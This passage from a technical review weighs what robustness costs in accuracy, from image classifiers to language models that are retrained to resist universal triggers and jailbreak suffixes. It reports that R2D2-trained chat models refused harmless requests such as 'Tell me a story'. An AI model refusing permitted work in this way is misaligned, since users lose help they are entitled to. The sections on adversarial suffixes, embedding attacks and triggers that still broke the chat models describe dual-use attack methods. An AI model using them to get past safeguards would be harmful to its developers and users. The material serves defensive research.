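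The sign of the score $f(x)$ gives the predicted class, and the loss $\phi$ is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second rewards giving the same answer to $x$ and to the most damaging nearby input $x'$, whether or not that answer is right. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on the second term, so a developer can vary $\lambda$ to train a series of models from weakly to strongly defended.

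*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports results for TRADES on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. An ordinary network had a clean error of 4.8% and a robust error of 99.2%, so its boundary error, the difference between the two, was 94.4%. TRADES had a clean error of 16.0% and a boundary error of 28.6%, compared with 12.7% and 41.5% for standard adversarial training. TRADES was therefore more robust overall than standard adversarial training but less accurate on clean images. The robust errors were measured with a single type of attack, and a stronger one would raise them.

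### Are real images far enough apart?

If an attacker can't make one class look like another, the argument for an unavoidable trade-off fails. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this on four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every training image, they found the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the closest such pair was 0.212 apart, while published attacks usually change pixels by at most 0.031. On the other three datasets, the smallest distance was also at least three times the usual attack size, after they set aside a handful of duplicates and badly labelled images.

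They then proved that such separation allows both perfect accuracy and robustness. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and that a classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. If an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly. On CIFAR-10, the separation of 0.212 gives an $r$ of 0.106, well above the attack size of 0.031.

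Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. In the invented task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes are not cleanly separated, because the bell curves overlap and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. The dispute is also partly about what counts as an attack. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes "relevant" perturbations, which change the true class of an input, from "irrelevant" ones, which don't, and warns that mixing up definitions of robustness produces contradictions that are only apparent. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but in the invented task even someone who knew all the probabilities would usually misclassify an attacked input.

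The separation argument has a gap, though, because the classifier in the proof has to be built from every possible member of each class, including the images it will be given later. Yang and colleagues trained ordinary network designs to over 99.8% accuracy under attack on three of the datasets, but only by including the test images in the training data. This shows that the networks can represent such a classifier, but it doesn't show that they can learn it from the data a developer has.

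Another of their experiments suggests that separation guarantees little. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, and the closest training images with different labels were still 0.125 apart, about twice the distance the theorem requires for attacks of size 0.031. An accurate and robust classifier for those images therefore exists, but nobody could train a classifier to predict random labels on new images. Separation rules out one reason for an unavoidable trade-off on these datasets, but it doesn't show that the right classifier can be learned from a realistic number of examples.

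The networks' scores suggest that the problem lies in learning. After standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. On clean images, the figures were 99.8% and 83.5%. The network fit its training data robustly but was much less robust on new images.

Better training closed part of the gap. Yang and colleagues added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, this raised one TRADES model's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy. Giving more weight to stability in TRADES doesn't always reduce clean accuracy, either.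 On CIFAR-10, raising that weight from its lowest to its middle setting improved clean accuracy by 0.6 points and robust accuracy by 3.0.

### Too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to having too little training data. On CIFAR-10, they found that the difference in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. They also argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists, because people can recognise slightly altered images. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and replied that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore fragile but informative details.

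It isn't obvious how extra examples with correct labels could make a model worse. A small case adapted from their paper shows how. A model has to predict a number from two inputs by giving each a weight. The right weights are 1 and 0, so the second input is irrelevant. With no useful data, a method that prefers small weights chooses 0 and 0. Now add one correct example in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½, so the model now uses an input that it should ignore. If both inputs average zero and the second has nine times the variance of the first, the mean squared error goes from

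$$1^2\times 1=1 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \left(\tfrac12\right)^2\times 1+\left(\tfrac12\right)^2\times 9=2.5$$

Adding one more example, with inputs 1 and 0, would set both weights correctly and bring the error to zero. The extra data does harm because there is enough of it to change the model but not enough to correct it.

Labelled images are expensive, so Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, in which the extra images can be unlabelled. The developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses it to label many unlabelled images, and then trains a robust model on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for a linear model without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data, this method never increases the error on clean inputs. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, a 2019 paper, reports that robust self-training also removes most of the trade-off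 in a simple curve-fitting problem.

On CIFAR-10 the method reduced the loss of accuracy but did not remove it. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. The same images also raised the clean accuracy of an ordinary network, from 95.2% to 96.4%. Between networks trained on the same data, the gap in clean accuracy therefore fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. The remaining gap could be due to the training method, the quality of the guessed labels or still too little data, and the experiment can't show how much of it, if any, is unavoidable.

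The effect of robust training on accuracy also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. When the attacks rotated and shifted images, Raghunathan and colleagues found that robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. Learning to ignore a small rotation also helps a model recognise ordinary photographs.

Tsipras and colleagues had seen what looks like the opposite effect of data. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and began to reduce it as they added more. Both findings may hold, but for different amounts of data. Raghunathan and colleagues cite work by Min and others in which, for weak attacks, the gap between robust and ordinary models first widens with more data and then closes. For attacks strong enough to change the right answer, the gap never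 closes. Min and others tested this only on simulated data.

A more recent paper, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), also stresses the amount of training data, and says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

### Model size and recent theory

A model may also be too simple to be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran showed in 2019 that on some tasks no linear classifier can be both, even though a more complex one can. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains why large networks lose accuracy, since those networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels. Simplicity does seem to matter for small networks. Yang and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST with the strictest of their TRADES settings. The smaller network's clean accuracy was 97.54%, compared with 99.20% after ordinary training. The larger network's was 99.59%, compared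 with 99.51%, so robust training did not reduce its accuracy.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, make this idea precise for two classes, with no restriction on the classifier. If an attacker can move inputs by $\epsilon$ and the most accurate boundary is smooth, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a distance proportional to $\epsilon$ of it. If the most accurate boundary has corners, the distance is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The unavoidable part of the trade-off therefore shrinks towards zero as attacks get smaller.

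This doesn't contradict the limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved, because the constant in front of $\epsilon$ typically grows with the number of features, and their attacker succeeds by making tiny changes to thousands of features at once. The guarantee is also far from practical for images. With a finite training set, it requires a number of examples that grows like $(1/\epsilon)^{Cd}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so for the usual attack size that number has thousands of digits. Morris and colleagues prove only that this much data is enough, and real photographs may require far less.

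*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also shows that more data and a more flexible model don't always remove the loss. It studies simplified transformers that learn a task from examples in their input, where each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. For some arrangements of the clouds, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, and for others it doesn't lower it at all. The trained model is the best possible one under attack, so a larger network could not do better. These clouds overlap, as do the classes in the 2018 task. Where classes don't overlap, there may be no such loss. In Go, the rules alone determine the best move, so there is no basic reason to expect a trade-off.

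### Where image benchmarks stand

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The robust models, the newest of which dates from 2024, come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same combination of four attacks. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

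| Benchmark and limit on the attack | Best ordinary model, clean | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, under attack | Average gap to an ordinary model of the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 99.50% | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 99.50% | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points |
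| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

The last column covers only robust models for which Bunzel could find the clean accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same design. The comparison is still not a controlled experiment, because the ordinary models' scores come from published papers and model collections with varying training methods. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models also had extra training data, which would make the accuracy loss from robustness look smaller than it is. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary models trained with an older recipe instead of an improved one, which also makes the loss look smaller.

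The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, the robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% accuracy on clean images, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. By 2024 the average was 77.35% and the gap was just under 14 points, so at least part of the earlier loss wasn't inherent to robustness. One robust CIFAR-10 model gets 75% of images right under attack and is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, so that level of robustness can't require a larger loss relative to that ordinary model. Nobody has yet built a model that is 90% accurate under the same attack, and that level could require a larger loss.

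## Is one shared trigger cheaper to defend against than a separate attack on each input?

A universal attack is harder to make than an input-specific one because a single perturbation has to work on images the attacker hasn't seen. A defence against universal attacks alone can therefore require less of the model. On CIFAR-10, training against universal perturbations has typically lowered clean accuracy by one or two points, compared with eight to eleven for training against input-specific attacks of the same size. The smaller loss comes with weaker protection against attackers who can tailor each input, and these measurements come from image models.

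### Three kinds of risk

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, compare a model's average loss under three conditions:

$$\rho_{\text{exp}}=\operatorname{E}\big[L(x,y)\big],\qquad \rho_{\text{uni}}=\max_{v\in S}\operatorname{E}\big[L(x+v,y)\big],\qquad \rho_{\text{adv}}=\operatorname{E}\Big[\max_{v\in S}L(x+v,y)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss on an input $x$ with label $y$, and $S$ is the set of perturbations $v$ open to the attacker, including no change at all. The expected risk $\rho_{\text{exp}}$ is the average loss without an attack. For the universal risk $\rho_{\text{uni}}$, the attacker chooses one perturbation that makes the average loss as large as possible. For the adversarial risk $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, the attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each input separately. The three always rise in the same order:

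$$\rho_{\text{exp}}\le\rho_{\text{uni}}\le\rho_{\text{adv}}$$

A universal attacker can do at least as much damage as no attacker, because they can leave every input unchanged. An input-specific attacker can do at least as much damage as a universal one, because they can use the best universal perturbation on every input and switch wherever another works better. Suppose one perturbation fools photographs A and B, and another fools only C. A universal attacker can fool two of the three, and an input-specific attacker can fool them all.

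A model with 45% robust accuracy against input-specific attacks of a given size gets at least 45% of inputs right under any universal perturbation of that size. Robustness to universal perturbations doesn't guarantee the same accuracy against input-specific attacks, so a developer who trains against input-specific attacks may be giving up capability for more protection than a universal attack requires.

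### How much weaker a shared attack can be

The risks can differ widely in a task that Tsipras and colleagues invented, which has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. The calculation below extends their task to shared perturbations and is not from their paper.

Let $\eta=3/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.03 when $d=10{,}000$, and suppose the classifier uses only the sign of the average of the weak features. That average has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. The attacker can change each feature by up to $2\eta$, which moves the average by up to six standard deviations.

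| Attack | Mean of the average, label 1 | Mean of the average, label −1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −3 | 99.9% |
| Each input shifted by $-2\eta y$ | −3 | 3 | 0.1% |
| All inputs shifted by $-2\eta$ | −3 | −9 | 50.1% |

The means are measured in standard deviations. The shared shift makes the classifier mislabel almost every input with label 1, but it moves inputs with label −1 further from the boundary. No shared shift can bring accuracy below 50%, because any shift that pushes one class towards the boundary pushes the other away by the same amount.

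The trade-off on this task becomes milder but doesn't disappear. If a classifier's clean error is $\delta$, its error on at least one of the two classes is no more than $\delta$. The attacker can use a shared shift to make the other class look like that one. By the same argument as for input-specific attacks, with a strong feature that is right 95% of the time, the classifier then gets at most $19\delta$ of the disguised class right. It might still get the whole of the remaining class right, so:

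$$\text{universal robust accuracy}\ \le\ \tfrac12\,(1+19\,\delta)$$

At 99% clean accuracy, a model's accuracy under a shared trigger can be at most 59.5%, compared with 19% under input-specific attacks. Each extra point of clean accuracy lowers this limit by 9.5 points for a shared trigger and by 19 points for input-specific attacks.

The 50% floor depends on having only two classes. With ten equally common classes, a perturbation that makes the classifier give the same answer every time leaves it right on only 10% of images. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) reports a universal perturbation that cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% to 9.2%. A shared attack on an undefended network can therefore be nearly as damaging as a separate attack on each image.

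Universal perturbations also affect classes unevenly in real networks. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* that one universal perturbation lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on every class except "bird". When they computed a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy fell to around 10% or less on all ten. An attacker would need to know an image's true class to use these perturbations, but they are useful in training.

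### Training on one perturbation per group

The obvious defence is to train on universal perturbations, but finding a good one takes many images and steps, and the network changes after every training batch. Reusing old perturbations takes less computation but works poorly. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes the gains from training on fixed, precomputed perturbations as marginal, which matches what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found.

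Mummadi and colleagues' shared adversarial training computes one perturbation for each group of images. On CIFAR-10, they divide each batch of 128 images into groups of up to 64. They start with a random perturbation for each group, calculate how each image's loss responds to small changes in its pixel values, and average those responses over the group. They then move the perturbation a fixed step in the direction that raises the average loss, and trim any change that exceeds the size limit. After four steps, they add the perturbation to every image in the group and train the network to label the images correctly.

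They also cap the loss on each image, so pushing the probability of the right label below 20% doesn't raise the loss any further. Without the cap, the search could reach a high average loss by making the network extremely confident in a wrong answer on a few images while leaving the rest alone.

Write $\rho_s$ for the average loss when every group of $s$ images shares its worst perturbation. Doubling the group size can never raise this loss:

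$$\rho_{\text{adv}}=\rho_1\ \ge\ \rho_2\ \ge\ \rho_4\ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ \rho_{\text{uni}}$$

If a group of 64 images is split into two groups of 32, the attacker can still use the shared perturbation on both halves, and may find a more damaging one for each. Larger groups therefore bring the training loss closer to the universal risk, and training does less to make the network resist perturbations that would work on only a few images. This takes the same computing time as standard adversarial training, 189 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 data. Two earlier defences that built up collections of universal perturbations took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds.

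### What shared training costs

Mummadi and colleagues search for one perturbation that makes a network wrong on 75% of images. The network's score is the size of the smallest such perturbation they can find, measured by its largest change to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. A score of 15 means they had to change pixel values by up to 15, so higher is better. They search for a new perturbation against each defended network. The score is an upper limit on true robustness, since a better search might succeed with a smaller change.

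They trained many versions of each defence, varying the size of the training attacks and the weight on attacked images. The ImageNet experiment used 200 of the 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Universal robustness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, shared, mild version | 93.36% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, shared, stronger version | 89.94% | 44.1 |
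| CIFAR-10, input-specific | 89.70% | 38.1 |
| ImageNet subset, ordinary | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet subset, shared, mild version | 77.41% | 15.0 |
| ImageNet subset, shared, stronger version | 72.74% | 25.64 |
| ImageNet subset, input-specific | 71.84% | 23.9 |

The mild versions raised robustness by at least half with almost no loss of accuracy. The stronger ones roughly tripled robustness but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 points on the ImageNet subset.

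The "no loss" result may hide a small loss from the defence. The defended CIFAR-10 networks were trained for 65 more passes than the ordinary one, which may have raised their accuracy by itself, and the most mildly defended network reached 93.72%, above the original. A control trained for 65 more passes on clean images would settle the question, but Mummadi and colleagues compare only with the original network.

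The advantage over input-specific training is also modest. Mummadi and colleagues report a gain of about 5 units of robustness on CIFAR-10 at equal accuracy. But another version of input-specific training scored 42.1 at 89.07% accuracy, close to the best shared result. Training on groups of eight images worked about as well as training on single images. On the ImageNet subset, the two methods had nearly the same robustness at around 76% accuracy. The scores are also noisy. In one series of input-specific networks, a slightly larger training attack lowered the score from 93.3 to 63.8, so gaps of a few units between single networks mean little.

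### The protection is of a different kind

Mummadi and colleagues also tested street scenes from Cityscapes, a dataset on which a network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The attacker tried to make the network output the labels of one particular street for every image, and succeeded if 95% of the pixels matched. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output would do. The researchers chose one network from each type of training that did about equally well on clean images, measured by overlap with the correct labels.

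| Training | Overlap, clean images | Input-specific robustness, targeted | Universal robustness, targeted | Universal robustness, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.3% | about 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| Input-specific | about 45% | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Shared | about 45% | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

Shared training gave nearly twice the protection against universal perturbations and about half as much against input-specific ones, for about the same loss on clean images. Each row is a single network, and the researchers tested the targeted universal perturbations on only 16 images, but the differences are large.

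Mummadi and colleagues suggest a reason. An input-specific attacker can add features of the target scene and also weaken features already in the image, such as the edges of a windowsill. A universal attacker can only add features, because it doesn't know where the edges will be. Training against a shared trigger therefore teaches the network to ignore added patterns, but protects it less against an attacker who weakens real ones.

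Shafahi and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10. Under a strong input-specific attack, a network trained against universal perturbations got 17.2% of images right, compared with 45.8% for one trained against input-specific attacks. An ordinary network got none right. A developer who expects attackers to have the time and access to tailor each input shouldn't rely on training against universal perturbations, even though it takes less computation.

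### One perturbation for the whole of training

Shafahi and colleagues avoid recomputing universal perturbations in another way. Their method, universal adversarial training, keeps a single perturbation throughout training and alternates between two small updates. One changes the network's weights to lower the loss on perturbed images, and the other changes the perturbation to raise it. This takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A variant that makes both updates from one calculation takes almost no longer than ordinary training. Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation that changes so gradually can stay effective as the network changes.

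Benz and colleagues later wrote their own version because the original code wasn't public, and added a second version that uses a separate perturbation for each class. The table below is for wide networks, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a universal attack.

| Dataset and source | Ordinary | Input-specific training | Universal training | One perturbation per class |
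|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues | 95.2%, 9.2% | 87.25%, 86.1% | 93.5%, 91.8% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, Benz and colleagues | 96.2%, 20.2% | 86.8%, 86.1% | 94.4%, 89.8% | 94.9%, 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Benz and colleagues | 81.9%, 5.4% | 60.5%, 59.8% | 76.0%, 71.8% | 77.1%, 74.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, Benz and colleagues | 97.6%, 49.6% | not reported | 89.0%, 81.3% | 91.0%, 90.4% |

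The replication supports the original finding on CIFAR-10. Universal training lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and input-specific training lowered it by 9.4, yet the universally trained network was also more accurate under universal attack. Input-specific training protects almost completely against universal attacks, as the ordering of the risks implies, but the network starts from a lower clean accuracy.

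Universal training sometimes lowers clean accuracy more than this, by 5.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.6 on the ten ImageNet classes. Using a separate perturbation for each class reduced these losses to 4.8 and 6.6 points and made the networks more robust, so some of the loss came from the training method. On the full ImageNet collection, Shafahi and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early and fairly small network, against pixel changes of up to 10 on the 0–255 scale. Its clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%, while its accuracy under universal attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%. The variant that needs less computation did worse on both, at 48.4% and 28.3%.

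A more recent method avoids computing universal perturbations during training. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, noticed that a universal perturbation concentrates the activity of a network's deeper layers in a few neurons. They alter clean images to produce the same concentration, then briefly retrain the network to label the altered images correctly, using at most 5% of the original training data. Across seven networks, clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points on average. The share of images that attackers could push into a chosen class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on attacked images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%.

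TRADES, which trains against input-specific attacks, lowered clean accuracy by 11 points in the same study. It cut attack success to 2.2%, about the same as the new method, and the networks classified 81.6% of attacked images correctly. DensePure, which removes noise from several copies of each image and takes a vote, lowered clean accuracy by 12.1 points and classified 80.2% of attacked images correctly. The new method blocks the attacker's chosen result about as well as these two and loses less clean accuracy, but it classifies fewer attacked images correctly, because many that no longer land in the attacker's chosen class land in another wrong one. Sun and colleagues appear to have reused perturbations made for the original networks, and new ones made for the retrained networks might do more damage.

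### When the developer wants a proof

These results all depend on how hard the researchers tried to break their networks. In certified training, the developer calculates limits on what a network could output under any perturbation of a given size, and trains it so that those limits prove many of its answers safe from such perturbations. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, adapted this to universal attacks by training the network on each image with perturbations computed for the other images in its batch.

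Their comparison isolates the accuracy lost to input-specific protection better than most because it changes only one part of the training method. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, their network had a clean accuracy of 63.12%. Adding each image's own perturbation back into training lowered that by nearly 13 points, to 50.24%, but raised the share of answers they could prove safe against a shared perturbation only from 39.88% to 40.06%.

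Provable protection still comes with a large loss of accuracy. In Xu and Singh's comparison, the class-by-class method of Benz and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 94.91%, more than 30 points higher, but they could prove only 1.51% of its answers safe. Attacks wouldn't necessarily succeed on the other 98%, because the checking method can miss robustness that exists, and it allows a different perturbation for every five images, which makes the attacker stronger than a truly universal one. For now, a developer can keep most of a model's accuracy only by accepting a failed search for attacks as enough evidence of universal protection.

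### Are the vulnerable directions also the useful ones?

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, give a reason to doubt that any such defence can avoid making the model less capable. They looked for the directions in image space along which the boundary between classes curves most sharply. Each direction is a pattern that one can add to any image at varying strength. When they added one such pattern, a mild diamond striping, to a picture of a deer and many other images, a network labelled them as frogs.

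Jetley and colleagues then kept only the components of test images that lay in chosen directions. In many cases the network classified almost as well as before using only a fairly small number of sharply curved directions, while the flattest directions contributed little. Universal perturbations and two kinds of input-specific attack had most of their strength in the directions that mattered for classification. The researchers conclude that a defence that suppresses the network's response to these directions must also lower its accuracy.

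In one test, researchers shrank images and enlarged them again, which discards fine detail. At 100 pixels a side instead of 227, AlexNet's accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. The share of input-specific perturbations that still changed the label fell from 100% to 41.65%, which seems a reasonable trade for the lost accuracy if the perturbations stay that small. Multiplying them by ten brought the share back up to 88.30%, though they were still faint compared with the images.

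This is good evidence against defences that discard information, but weaker evidence against retraining. Jetley and colleagues studied networks that had not been trained to resist attacks, and a retrained network can learn to use other features. They accept that a network that uses features in a more sophisticated way might escape the problem. Mummadi and colleagues call for the analysis to be repeated on defended networks, because they found that theirs no longer gave almost every attacked image the same label.

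The directions used by universal attacks also seem less valuable than those used by input-specific ones. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) measured this by giving each image a random label and adding a perturbation that pushed a network towards that label. A new network trained on these images could learn the labels only from the perturbations. If it then classified ordinary images correctly, the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

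The new network classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly after learning from input-specific perturbations, and 23.2% after learning from universal ones. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. A network that ignores universal perturbations should therefore lose some useful information, but much less than one that ignores input-specific perturbations. The 23.2% could understate how much useful information universal perturbations contain, because it may partly reflect how hard it is to learn from a few repeated patterns.

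Park and colleagues also varied how many images each perturbation had to fool. The new network's accuracy was 57.4% with groups of eight, 34.3% with groups of 16 and 21.8% with groups of 32. Mummadi and colleagues likewise found little benefit from groups of eight on CIFAR-10 but a clear benefit from groups of 64. The experiments used different data, but they suggest that sharing a perturbation among more images makes it less dependent on features the network needs.

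A defence can also stop universal attacks without making each image much safer. Universal perturbations rely on decision boundaries that run in similar directions around different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that without this similarity, the perturbations would have to be at least ten times as large on ImageNet. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that input-specific perturbations no longer share a direction in adversarially trained networks, so one perturbation can't fool the model on every image, though each image may still be vulnerable to its own small perturbation.

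### What carries over to text

The ordering of the three risks holds for text triggers, because the proof requires only that the attacker be allowed to add nothing and to use the same trigger on every input. In principle, a developer could also train on groups of texts by searching for one trigger per group, and larger groups would again bring the training loss closer to the universal risk. The effect should also be uneven across classes. A trigger that makes a model label positive reviews as negative leaves most negative reviews correctly labelled, so even if it worked on every positive review, accuracy on a balanced set would be near 50%.

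The amount of computation needed for images doesn't carry over to text. Pixel values can change by small amounts in any direction, so a few steps produce a useful perturbation. Tokens are discrete, so a search has to try out replacements, which makes it much harder to produce fresh triggers throughout training. Chaubey and colleagues mention a universal perturbation for text that is a single vector, which is closer to the image case, but someone who can only type into a chat window can't add an arbitrary vector to the model's internal representation of the words.

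The image results also hold only up to a stated pixel limit, whereas an attacker who inserts a trigger can use any token and is restricted mainly by length. Insertion may still help the defender in one respect, because it leaves every original word in place, while a strong image perturbation can hide the picture. A model that ignored the trigger would therefore have all the information it needed. However, if the explanation for the Cityscapes result applies to text, training on inserted triggers would be less effective against an attacker who also deletes or replaces words.

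Universal jailbreaks fit the theory worst, because the wording that reaches the model can vary with the question. The more freedom the strategy allows to vary the wording, the closer the universal risk comes to the adversarial risk, and with complete freedom the two are equal. A defence that has fewer drawbacks because it assumes a fixed string would then lose that advantage.

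## What does retraining a language model to resist triggers cost?

Language models retrained to resist attacks have lost anywhere from nothing measurable to almost their entire score on science and maths tests. The largest losses on these tests came from training on refusals alone, with no ordinary tasks mixed in. Most studies test attacks tailored to each request, so they show little about universal triggers. Two studies search for one trigger to use on every input. One defends a film-review classifier, and the other defends two chat models, which the trigger still broke more than half the time.

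Developers have a practical reason to accept some loss of capability. Xu and colleagues point out that a retrained model's protection is in its weights, so the model costs almost nothing extra to run. But retraining is expensive, and developers have to repeat it for every model.

### Adding known triggers to the training data

The simplest method is to find a trigger, attach it to correctly labelled training examples, retrain the model on them, and then search for a new trigger. Arockiaraj and colleagues ran 100 rounds of this on their sentiment classifier in about two hours. The attack was universal, and it was also adaptive because each round's search targeted the retrained model. They also reported clean accuracy for three mixes of training data.

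| Data used for retraining | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews, and copies with triggers on 60% | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original reviews, and copies with triggers on all | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Only reviews with triggers | 83.9% | 48.8% |

The undefended classifier scored 3% under attack here. The paper's summary gives 12%, but that figure seems to come from a different classifier attacked with more natural triggers. The best version, trained only on reviews with triggers, was slightly more accurate on clean reviews than the original. Arockiaraj and colleagues suggest that the triggers made the training data more varied.

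A simpler possible explanation is that retraining just made the classifier more likely to answer "negative". The attack turned negative predictions into positive ones, and the researchers measured accuracy only on negative reviews. A classifier with this bias would score higher on those reviews, with or without a trigger, and lower on positive reviews, which weren't tested. The percentages fit a set of 428 negative reviews, on which a gain of 1.4 points is six reviews, and the scores fluctuated from round to round. The experiment shows that retraining helps against new universal triggers, but not whether the classifier lost accuracy overall.

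### Training against disturbed embeddings

Chat models need a more elaborate version of this method because developers want them to refuse harmful requests whatever text an attacker adds. Computing a single adversarial suffix can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, but Mazeika and colleagues trained on such suffixes in 2024 with a method called R2D2. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues then cut the computation by a factor of 299 by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Embeddings can change gradually, as pixels can, so damaging changes are quick to find.

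Their method, continuous adversarial training, alternates between two steps. The inner step takes a harmful request and finds the small change to its embeddings that makes a harmful answer most likely. The outer step adjusts the model's weights so that it refuses despite that change, while also training it on ordinary conversations. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the objective, which in simpler notation is:

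$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \log p_\theta\big(h\mid e(x)+\delta\big)$$

$$\min_\theta\ \Big\{\alpha\,\operatorname{E}\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(h\mid e(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_\theta(r\mid e(x)+\delta^{*})}\Big]-\operatorname{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid u)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $e(x)$ its embeddings, $h$ a harmful answer and $r$ a refusal. The change $\delta^{*}$ can move each token's embedding by at most $\epsilon$. The model, with weights $\theta$, gives each answer a probability $p_\theta$. The first term of the objective falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. The second falls as a good answer $a$ to an ordinary request $u$ becomes more likely.

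A larger weight $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on refusing, and at $\alpha = 0$ only the training on ordinary conversations remains. Without the term for ordinary conversations, a model could do very well in training by refusing everything, which is why Mazeika and colleagues had included a similar term in R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues also weaken the pressure to refuse once refusal is likely enough.

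Even with the second term, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests when Xhonneux and colleagues put them in its chat format. They tested 40 requests, such as "Tell me a story", which had the same grammatical style as the harmful requests used in training. Models trained with disturbed embeddings refused far fewer of them. R2D2's original tests missed this problem because they used the chat format for harmful requests but not for ordinary questions, although real users can't switch the format off.

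### How much answer quality the models lose

Xhonneux and colleagues report that their method maintains usefulness on multiple-choice tests and a conversation test. Fu and Wang found much larger losses in usefulness when they applied the method to six small open models. They measured how often a strong language model preferred a model's answers to those of Davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, adjusted for length. The attack success rates below are averages over six types of attack. "Regularised" is Fu and Wang's own variant.

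| Model | Attack success: original | Continuous | Regularised | Win rate: original | Continuous | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
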